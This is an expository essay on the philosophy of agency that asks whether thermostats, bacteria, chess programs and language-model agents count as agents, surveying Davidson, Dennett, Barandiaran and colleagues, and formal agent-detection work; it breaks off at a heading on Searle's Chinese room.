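# What would make a machine an agent: intentionality, goals and the cost of computation

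## Agents, mechanisms and the question between them

In philosophy and in computer science, an agent is a system that acts, as opposed to one in which things merely happen. Nearly everyone counts people as agents, but there is much less agreement about other systems. A person who feels cold gets up and shuts the window. A bacterium in a drop of water swims toward sugar. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below eighteen degrees. All three obey the same physics, and a scientist could hope to trace each movement through an unbroken chain of causes without finding a separate step called "acting". Yet most people would say that the person acted, would hesitate to say so of the bacterium, and would say it of the thermostat only figuratively.

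Being active is not enough to make something an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that a fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not. It adds that a long tradition sets apart a third group, the things people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. Ludwig Wittgenstein put the puzzle as a subtraction: when someone raises an arm, the arm goes up, so what is left over once we take away the mere rising?

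### Mechanism, algorithm, agent

A mechanism is a system whose behaviour we can fully explain by its parts and how they affect one another. Philosophers of science mostly use a similarly thin definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) credits Stuart Glennan and others with a version in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. A mechanism in this sense need not have a purpose or even work regularly. The greenhouse effect is a mechanism whose parts include the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. A thermostat is also a mechanism, and on the usual scientific picture so are bacteria and people. Whether a mechanism can also be an agent is disputed. One might think that a complete mechanical explanation makes the word "agent" unnecessary, or that agents are a special sort of mechanism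 and we need to find out which sort.

An algorithm, such as long division, is a precisely defined sequence of operations that performs a computation. It does nothing until something runs it, which takes time and energy. Mechanisms as different as a computer chip and a schoolchild with a pencil can run the same algorithm. If agency depends on how a machine's program is run, for example on who supplies the energy, then knowing the whole program is not enough to determine whether the machine is an agent.

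### Intentionality is not intention

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a picture of a dog. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. The targets need not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who is fictional, but can kiss only someone real. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have this property and that nothing else does.

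An intention is a commitment to a course of action. Like beliefs, hopes and hatreds, it has intentionality, meaning that it is about something, but it differs from them in the part it plays in bringing actions about. A map of Lisbon is about Lisbon but has no intentions. (Whether the map's aboutness is original or derived from the people who use it is a separate problem.) So a researcher who finds that some pattern inside a chess program represents the position on the board has learned something about intentionality, but has not yet shown that the program intends to win. Intentions do require intentionality, since nobody can intend to visit the dentist without being in some state that is about the dentist.

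### The standard theory of action

The default account of agency in English-language philosophy comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* separates this account into two layers, and one can accept the first without the second.

The first layer, the standard conception, explains action in terms of intentional action. In Davidson's example, someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, and so also alerts a burglar. On his view, this is one event with three descriptions. The person intentionally flipped the switch and turned on the light, but did not intentionally alert the burglar, because they didn't know he was there. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the same movement is intentional under another description. A tic or a stumble is not an action because it is not intentional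 under any description.

The second layer, the standard theory, adds causes. A movement is intentional when the agent's beliefs and desires make sense of it from the agent's point of view and also cause it in the right way. To see why causes matter, suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of states would make sense of the trip. If Larry in fact went for the haircut, something must make that true, and Davidson's answer was that the first pair caused the trip and the second did not. Since then, philosophers who reject causal theories have needed another way to explain the difference. Later causal theorists, following Michael Bratman, usually put an intention between the desire and the movement, because someone who wants clean teeth and believes that dentists clean them still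 won't go to the dentist until they decide to.

The phrase "in the right way" is needed because beliefs and desires can cause a movement that is not an action. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands open. His belief and desire have caused him to loosen his grip, but he has not acted. Harry Frankfurt proposed that the cause must keep guiding the movement while it lasts. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances, so that a man letting go on purpose would adjust his hands if the rope turned out to be sticky. None of these proposals has ended the argument. For machines, though, these conditions are easier to meet than the requirement of beliefs and desires. Engineers routinely build systems with guidance and feedback, and even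 a thermostat has a little of both.

The same difficulty already arises with animals. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, that animals lack this concept, and that they therefore never act intentionally. Since he also defined action through intentional action, he seems committed to denying that a cat stalking a bird is performing an action. Few philosophers now accept this conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund". Some critics propose a weaker requirement. Fred Dretske, for example, required only representations that experience has shaped. Others argue that certain animals meet the more demanding requirement, and cite planning in chimpanzees. Neither approach obviously extends to bacteria. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes the problem to the choice of starting point, because philosophers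 who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to say anything positive about more elementary agents.

Defenders of the standard theory can reasonably limit it to intentional agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds. This protects the theory from counterexamples but leaves open whether bacteria are agents. For machines, the question becomes whether they have beliefs and desires. People who adopt Daniel Dennett's intentional stance ascribe beliefs wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, so they will often answer yes. Realists will first want to find the right states inside the machine.

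### What computer scientists call an agent

Computer scientists require much less of an agent. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this definition excludes very little, since every program is an agent if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output.

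Franklin and Graesser's own definition is narrower. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might qualify. A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a room without light. A bacterium and a thermostat both qualify, and Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat with the remark that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They granted that the class was too large to be of much use without further required properties, such as learning or mobility.

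The weak spot in their definition is the word "own". A system's agenda may consist of drives that evolved or goals that a designer put in, and either counts as the system's own. The thermostat's agenda is then to keep the room at eighteen degrees, a temperature chosen by the last person to set the dial. If that is enough for ownership, the definition sorts systems by whether their outputs affect their later inputs. Engineers need that distinction, but it does not obviously separate acting from things merely happening.

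In current usage, a machine must do more to count as an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) draws the contrast this way: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A language model alone maps a prompt to a response and retains nothing. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with memory and tools, so that it persists, initiates steps and works in surroundings that nobody has fully described to it in advance. Foster also separates executing a policy from generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a piece of software that keeps a cluster of computers in a desired state, applies corrections that a developer wrote beforehand. A thermostat clearly belongs in the same category. A language-model agent, given a goal in plain English, composes a new course of action. Foster's distinction still allows the goal to come entirely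 from the user.

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree, rather than drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no profile. A sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, has a low one, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand in a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva. They observe that humans still set most of the goals for present AI systems, while the systems have freedom over subgoals and plans.

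Profiles help compare systems but are less useful for settling what agency is. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, illustrates the disagreement with a slime mould, a single cell with no nervous system that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist sees minimal agency in its feedback loops, a developmental biologist sees a clear case of goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist may see no agency at all. Hallgren concludes that these are choices of model, each useful for different predictions. Anyone who thinks there is also a fact about whether a system is an agent has to say what a system needs to be one.

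### Conditions for a minimal agent

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the most careful attempt to say what makes a simple system an agent. It starts from a description meant to be uncontroversial, that an agent is a system doing something by itself according to goals or norms in an environment, and draws three conditions from it.

The first is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them for convenience, whereas a cell produces the membrane that bounds it. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

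Next, the system must be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. The obvious reading is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. They reject it because of gliding birds: the wind does nearly all the work, and yet a bird gliding to a target is surely acting. Measures of statistical influence do no better, since a man who dives off a cliff and a man who falls off it are, for most of the way down, physically much alike. They settle on something weaker than causation. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which the two affect each other:

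```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S),   with p in Q
```

The first two lines are symmetrical, since each side changes as a function of both. The third is asymmetrical because, for some stretch of time T, the system alters some of the conditions, p, that govern the coupling. The diver does this by pushing off from the cliff edge, and then falls under gravity.

The remaining condition is normativity. An agent regulates its activity by a norm, so it can fail, as a planet cannot fail to obey gravity. And the norm must arise from the system's own organisation, not from an observer's idea of what it ought to be doing. Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases:

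| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient, under the control of its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

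Warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standards, but its mother acts to provide it.

Under their full definition, an agent meets all three conditions by being a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network depends on conditions in its environment, and it adjusts how it interacts with that environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. For machines, this implies that a system optimising a function somebody fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. It also implies that a machine would have to "benefit" or "suffer" from what it does, in a way that matters to its continued activity, to be an agent.

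The paper treats life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, and suggests that habits or patterns of neural activity might form self-sustaining networks of the right kind, perhaps in robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the account more strictly, as requiring metabolism, and infers that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency. A more serious worry, which the paper itself raises, is that the person building the model often decides whether something counts as a condition of the coupling or as just another variable, even though the definition was meant to make agency independent of the observer.

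### Two further conditions and seven cases

Each of those consequences has a counterpart in a two-part proposal about computation. An agent must bear the cost of running its own algorithms (the cost condition) and must itself limit which goals its processing serves (the goal condition).

Neither condition mentions cells or metabolism, and neither by itself excludes machines. Some critics of AI would exclude them anyway. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, so it either acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all. If that is right, no algorithm could meet the goal condition.

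Seven cases are enough to pull the rival accounts apart.

- A rock rolls down a hill. It runs no algorithm, and an account that makes it an agent has gone wrong somewhere.
- A thermostat senses, responds and corrects, all in the service of a temperature that somebody else picked.
- A food-seeking bacterium such as *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella and changes direction more or less often as the concentration of food falls or rises. It has no map, and no access to its own movement through space. All it has to go on is one quantity going up and down.
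- A chess program pursues a single goal, sometimes better than any human. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and according to Chai and Railton its play improved as its developers took human input away. The developers still chose the games.
- A robot that recharges itself heads for a socket when its battery runs low. Someone else pays the electricity bill, but if the robot misses the socket it stops.
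- A language-model agent accepts a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps, often including steps its user would not have thought of. The computers that run it may be on another continent and belong to a company that the user has never dealt with.
- A human being is the case that every account has to get right. Even here the tremor is a reminder that not every movement of an agent's body is something the agent does.

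## Agency as the observer's best description

One way to sort these seven cases is to ask how an outsider would best predict each of them. Nobody predicts where a rock will roll by asking what it wants, but almost everyone predicts a chess program's moves that way. A player who leaves a queen undefended expects the program to take it, and is usually right without having read the code. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the distinction between agents and other things consists entirely of this difference in how people predict them.

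### Three ways of predicting a system

Dennett first set out his approach to predicting a system's behavior in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's actual state and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, and for a rock it works in practice too. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, usually without looking inside, which is how most people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. This takes much less work than doing the physics, but it fails if the clock is broken. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

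Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* compares two views of such descriptions. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact about which an observer can make educated guesses. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent. Dennett takes something from both views. He holds that whether the intentional stance predicts a thing's behavior is an objective matter, and that if it does so reliably across a wide range of situations, the thing really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact inside it to check.

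For a system to count as an agent, the intentional stance must be the most efficient way to predict it, not just a reliable one. Otherwise a rock would qualify, since one can predict that it will reach the bottom of a hill by supposing that it wants to get there, and be right nearly every time. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett applied this efficiency test to computers and concluded that some of them "undeniably are intentional systems". He left open at the time whether they really had thoughts or desires, but later gave up that reservation. The same argument now comes up for language models. Programmers normally understand software from the design stance, since they wrote it to do something definite, but nobody wrote the rules by which a language model answers a question. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the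 intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what such models do.

Dennett's best-known illustration, which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, helps clarify what "efficient" means. A Martian with enormous computing power and an ordinary Earthling compete to predict what will follow a telephone call in which a woman asks her husband, who is on his way home with his boss, to pick up some wine. The Martian calculates everything from the physics, including how the car slows down at a crossroads five miles from the house and so avoids a collision. The Earthling just expects two people to arrive with a bottle. Both are right, but the Earthling's prediction looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how the Earthling knew that the man who went into the shop would get back into the car.

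Only the Earthling saves any computation here. The driver's brain uses the same energy and goes through the same steps whoever is watching. On Dennett's account, then, the driver is an agent because treating him as one would spare somebody else a lot of calculation, and it doesn't matter who supplies the energy for his own. This separates the account from the cost condition, since a thermostat that runs on its own solar panel is exactly as easy to predict as one on the mains.

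### When a pattern is real

If agency is a pattern that predictors exploit, it may still exist outside their heads. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued for this with six printed pictures. Each has 900 dots in rows of ninety, and came from a program that prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars. Dennett then added random noise, a little in one picture and enough in another to hide the bars. Anyone can send a picture dot by dot in 900 bits, but "five bars, with the following exceptions" is much shorter if the exceptions are few. Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

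If noise has flipped one dot in a hundred, an ideal code needs about 73 bits to specify which ones, plus a short description of the bars. With one dot in four flipped, it needs about 730 bits, still fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. With one in two flipped, it needs the full 900, so describing the bars saves nothing and the pattern is gone. These figures don't depend on whether anyone can see the bars. The same 900 bits written as hexadecimal digits would look like gibberish to a person but would still contain the pattern.

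Dennett thought beliefs are like centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical object, but physicists who calculate with it get the right answers. He contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He called this position mild realism. It lies between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the patterns we describe as beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation.

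Dennett's argument seems right as a defence of patterns, but it is not yet a test for agency. The path of a rock is also a real pattern, and Newton's laws compress it extremely well. An agent must have a pattern that can be described more compactly in terms of goals than in any other terms, and Dennett offered no way to measure this.

### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. Their observer sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. A device, in their vocabulary, is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. To describe a system as an agent, the observer names a goal and lets the behaviour follow from pursuing it. The observer starts at even odds between the two kinds of description and applies Bayes' rule:

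```
P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G = probability of the behaviour, averaged over agent descriptions
D = probability of the behaviour, averaged over device descriptions
    (each description weighted by its prior probability)
```

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In an agent description, the triangle has one balloon as its goal and mostly takes the best step towards it. A device description is a table that gives a move for each of the 24 combinations of the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. The scores below measure misfit (the negative logarithm of the probability), so lower is better.

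| What the triangle does | Device misfit | Agent misfit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
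| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy trip to the blue one gives nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and getting there, even by a bad route, is good evidence of trying. The trip that changes balloons halfway is more troubling, because the verdict on the same movements depends on what the observer counts as an agent. If agents may switch goals, the agent score is 30.3. If each agent must keep a single goal, the score is 92.1 and the device description is the better one.

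A smaller case shows the role of the prior more clearly. Suppose a system turns left at each of ten junctions. The observer thinks the system might have any of four goals, all equally likely, and only one of them lies to the left at every junction. An agent turns toward its goal 90% of the time.

```
agent:                 0.25 × 0.9^10  ≈ 0.087
coin-flipping device:  0.5^10         ≈ 0.001
```

The other three goals contribute almost nothing, so the odds favour an agent over a coin-flipper by about 89 to 1. But a device that always turns left would give the ten turns a probability of 1, which no agent that makes mistakes can match. The result therefore depends on the prior probability of this device. If the observer gives it a quarter of the prior probability for devices and the rest to the coin-flipper, the system is an agent with probability 0.26. If the observer gives it one per cent,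 that probability is 0.89. An agent and a device are equally probable when its share is about one in twelve.

Watching the system turn left ten more times weakens the case for describing it as an agent, because the always-left description still predicts every turn. Moving the goal to the other side and watching where the system turns would help distinguish the two descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. Dennett had called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and they explain that it is a borderline case because its description as a device, "if it is too cold, heat", is about as short as its description as an agent, "keep the room near the set temperature". Their more surprising example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play at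 a high level by reacting to the board without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device would mostly require a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" takes four words, so a purely reactive system can count as a very clear case of an agent.

How the observer accounts for computation also matters. In the most general version of the theory, the devices are all possible computer programs, and a program's prior probability halves with each extra bit of its length, however slowly it runs. One of these programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out how to pursue it. The observer can use it to redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can be. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for running time. But the planning in agent descriptions goes unpenalized, so everything may then look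 like an agent, and they propose a penalty on agents to compensate. None of these penalties depends on how much computation the system itself uses.

### Goals and beliefs for everything

The observer in the grid world knew the layout and considered four goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what happens when the observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs. They model a system as a stochastic process that takes in signals and produces outputs with certain probabilities. Their observer knows all these probabilities, including how the system would respond to signals it never receives.

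To attribute a state of mind to the system, the observer imagines an environment that reacts to the system's outputs and may at any step produce a success signal, which the system cannot see. This environment represents both the beliefs about its surroundings and the goals that the observer attributes to the system. The attribution is permissible if the system's actual behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

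Every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be a trivial one (if nothing the system does affects its chance of success, any behaviour is optimal). A stricter test requires an environment in which the system's behaviour is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that the systems which pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones. Random behaviour fails because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the behaviours it combines. Any deterministic behaviour passes because the observer can imagine an environment in which the slightest departure from it permanently removes all chance of success. For example, an observer can interpret a rock rolling down a hill as perfectly rational by attributing to it the belief that rolling in any other way would do this.

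McGregor and colleagues call this a sort of no-go theorem and point out that it is a problem for the method of Orseau and colleagues. Being optimal for some goal does not make behaviour distinctive, so an observer cannot detect agents by looking for optimality. In the grid world, Orseau and colleagues could separate agents from devices because of the short list of goals and the priors they used.

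The beliefs an observer attributes to a system can also differ from what an outsider would believe on the same evidence. Suppose that a system either succeeds at its first step and lands in room X, which happens nine times in ten, or fails and lands in room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since only one success counts, the system should always choose B, although it is probably in X. To interpret this choice as the pursuit of success from now on, the observer must credit the system with the belief that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues call the general rule value-laden filtering: the attributed beliefs are updated both on what the system senses and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. The rule fails for some systems with limited memory.

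McGregor and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their framework. It separates consistent attributions from inconsistent ones but cannot rank the consistent ones, so it leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. It also ignores how a belief is represented. A person may be sure that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever having considered whether the square of that number is 49, and the formalism does not distinguish these beliefs. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the way to rank attributions is through bounded rationality, that is, the limits on a system's memory and thinking. If so, deciding which systems are worth describing as agents may require looking at the resources their own computation uses.

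### Changing what actions do

The always-left device still counted as an agent because the observer only watched it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not fit. It stops the water as well as any agent could, so a measure based only on actual behaviour might count it as one, but it would not adapt if the pipe were widened.

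Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slides the wrong way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

```
P(cheese | mouse heads right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
P(cheese | mouse heads left)  = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
```

If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will head left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Its policy therefore responds both to where the cheese is and to how the ice works. To find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter delivers cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes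 in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that runs such tests on every pair of variables in a model, and prove that it correctly identifies the decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

Suppose a thermostat is set to eighteen degrees and someone replaces the heater with a cooler on the same switch. When the room is at seventeen, the thermostat turns the cooler on and keeps it on, making the room as cold as the cooler can, because the thermostat's only rule is "on below eighteen". It does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a thermostat that switches on *above* eighteen. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system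 as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy no longer changes after training.

Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This fits the common intuition that a thermostat's goal belongs to somebody else, but it is harder to accept for bacteria. Suppose a fault in its motor made *E. coli* turn when it would normally swim straight, and swim straight when it would normally turn. A single bacterium would presumably keep responding to food in the old way and do badly, while natural selection could correct the fault over many generations. On that reading, the agent is the lineage rather than the bacterium, yet Barandiaran and colleagues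 used the bacterium as their one clear case of an agent.

Treating adaptation as a matter of degree can soften the clash. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for a research group on the causal analysis of AI incentives, use a ladder from Dennett that ranks systems by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models on the top rung because a user can teach them things in the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with a blanket rule that a policy stops being an agent once training ends. A language model's weights do not change while it works, but if a user says that two buttons have swapped places, the model may well change which one it presses. Whether it has adapted depends on whether "policy" means the fixed network or what the network does in a given conversation.

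### When nothing predicts the system

Another tradition links agency to unpredictability. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, trace the idea to the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet from Kepler's laws without tracking its molecules. A computationally irreducible process allows no such shortcut, so one has to simulate it more or less step by step to find out what it will do. Wolfram suspected that brains are computationally irreducible and that this is why human will appears free.

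Seth Lloyd used a diagonal argument to support a similar conclusion. Suppose a general method could always determine, within time T, what any decision-maker would decide within time T. Then, roughly speaking, someone could build a decision-maker that runs the method on itself and does the opposite. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. Likewise, decision-makers cannot in general know what they will decide without going through the process of deciding.

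Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will which appears free need not be free, and Krumm and Müller take this seriously. They describe a cook named John who thinks of his late Canadian wife one morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his apartment and locked a computer in a safe to work out what he would make. The computer might finish before breakfast or long after. It would be strange if John's freedom depended on which, so the speed of prediction cannot be what matters. Krumm and Müller think John should care whether the computer could have got the answer *without* anything that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. They say a process has computational sourcehood if practically every successful reproduction of it must contain a near-exact image of its steps. They conjecture that most processes have it, but have been unable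 to prove this or even settle on the right formal statement.

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), Azadi goes further and presents a theorem that autonomy implies undecidability, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about what an autonomous system will do. Azadi also claims that no AI system can have genuine agency, however complex it is. The irreducibility argument does not support this second claim, since Wolfram's examples of irreducible processes are simple programs that run on ordinary computers. Azadi takes the claim from Johannes Jaeger, who argues separately that algorithms cannot give rise to agency.

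Irreducibility seems to be the wrong property for identifying agency. It is not sufficient, because Wolfram's simple programs have it without being agents. Agency does not seem to require much unpredictability either, since a woman who orders the same coffee every morning is easy to predict but is still an agent. Even *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), which uses a demanding notion of being the source of one's actions, declines to infer agency from computational hardness. The unpredictability that irreducibility theorists have noticed may concern only the details of behaviour. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves in a chess game, so an observer can know what a player is trying to do without knowing which of the remaining moves the player will make.

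### Is agency relative to a frame?

The answers each of these accounts gave depended on something the observer had to supply, such as a list of goals or a boundary around the thermostat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but split the norm condition in two, so that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that applying any of these four conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. A reference frame is a set of such choices.

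To illustrate the problem of drawing a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, whether it belongs to the person or to the surroundings depends on what the person is doing with it. A learning program raises the same problem, because one can include its whole neural network in the agent or only the last few layers.

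For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its goal. In a common design for learning programs, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of this design and one in a coarser model, and regard both models as accurate. When a person and a robot share the same goal, the algorithm treats them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error.

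The argument about goals draws on a known result in machine learning that behaviour alone never determines a goal, because a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues add that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Whether a policy is adapting also depends on how the observer describes it. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adapting if any change of output counts, but not if the observer treats it as a single fixed function.

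Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that a definition of frames and a formal proof are still to come. The weak step is from the claim that someone must choose a frame to the claim that the choice is "arbitrary", a word they use repeatedly. The zero reward function fits every behaviour but predicts none, which by Dennett's standard is a good reason to reject it. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be used to select frames, but they don't defend any particular principle. If some such principle is correct, the choice of frame is not arbitrary.

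Even if they are right that every judgement of agency is relative to a frame, the example of velocity suggests that agency can still be real. A train moves at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to a seated passenger. Both velocities are matters of fact, though neither is the one true velocity, and nobody needs to measure them. Similarly, a frame for judging agency is a set of choices that someone could make, and what follows from those choices holds whether or not anyone makes them. This answers the worry of Barandiaran and colleagues about an endless series of observers. Once the variables and the time allowed for learning are fixed, it is an experimental fact that the mouse changes direction and the thermostat does not.

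However, nobody has yet fully worked out the comparison with velocity. Physicists know exactly what a frame is, how to convert velocities from one frame to another, and which facts stay the same in all of them, such as whether two trains collide. Nobody has a rule for converting a judgement that something is an agent from one frame to another, or has shown what, if anything, stays the same. Until someone does, "relative to a frame" could turn out to mean something similar to what it means for velocity, or only that people use the word "agent" in different ways.

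A realist can accept that describing a system always involves choices and still maintain that facts about the system make some choices better than others. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests how. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. A physiologist who studied each mechanism separately would find nothing that they all share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks. They are united by getting food, so a description that omits this goal misses something. An ordinary thermostat uses a single mechanism in every case, so saying that it wants the room at eighteen degrees adds nothing. Bennett's unity condition thus gives a reason, based on how the system works, for using goals to describe the animal but not the thermostat.

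A similar reply applies to the boundary. Abel and colleagues choose examples in which the boundary is optional, such as a stick in someone's hand or the layers of a network. Barandiaran and colleagues were thinking of a cell, which dies if it stops repairing its membrane. A biologist can draw the boundary elsewhere for some purpose, but not all boundaries are equally good, because only one corresponds to something the cell has to maintain to exist.

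This reply is much easier to give for cells than for machines. With a language-model agent, one could draw the boundary around the trained network, the program that runs it in a loop, the tools it calls or the computers in the data centre, and so far nothing in the system maintains any of these boundaries the way a cell maintains its membrane. A realist about machine agency would have to find something that does, or accept that whoever describes such a system chooses its boundary.

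## What makes a machine's states about anything

If we say that a chess program took the queen because it wanted to win, we credit it with a desire, and a desire must be about something. For Dennett, it is enough that attributing the desire predicts the program's moves. A realist requires a state inside the machine that is about the game whether or not anyone finds it useful to think so. Such a state would have original intentionality, which many philosophers call "intrinsic". A map of Lisbon has only derived intentionality, because the people who draw and read maps make it about Lisbon. If computers are like maps in this respect, no program has beliefs or desires of its own, and on the standard theory of action no program acts.

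### Searle's Chinese room

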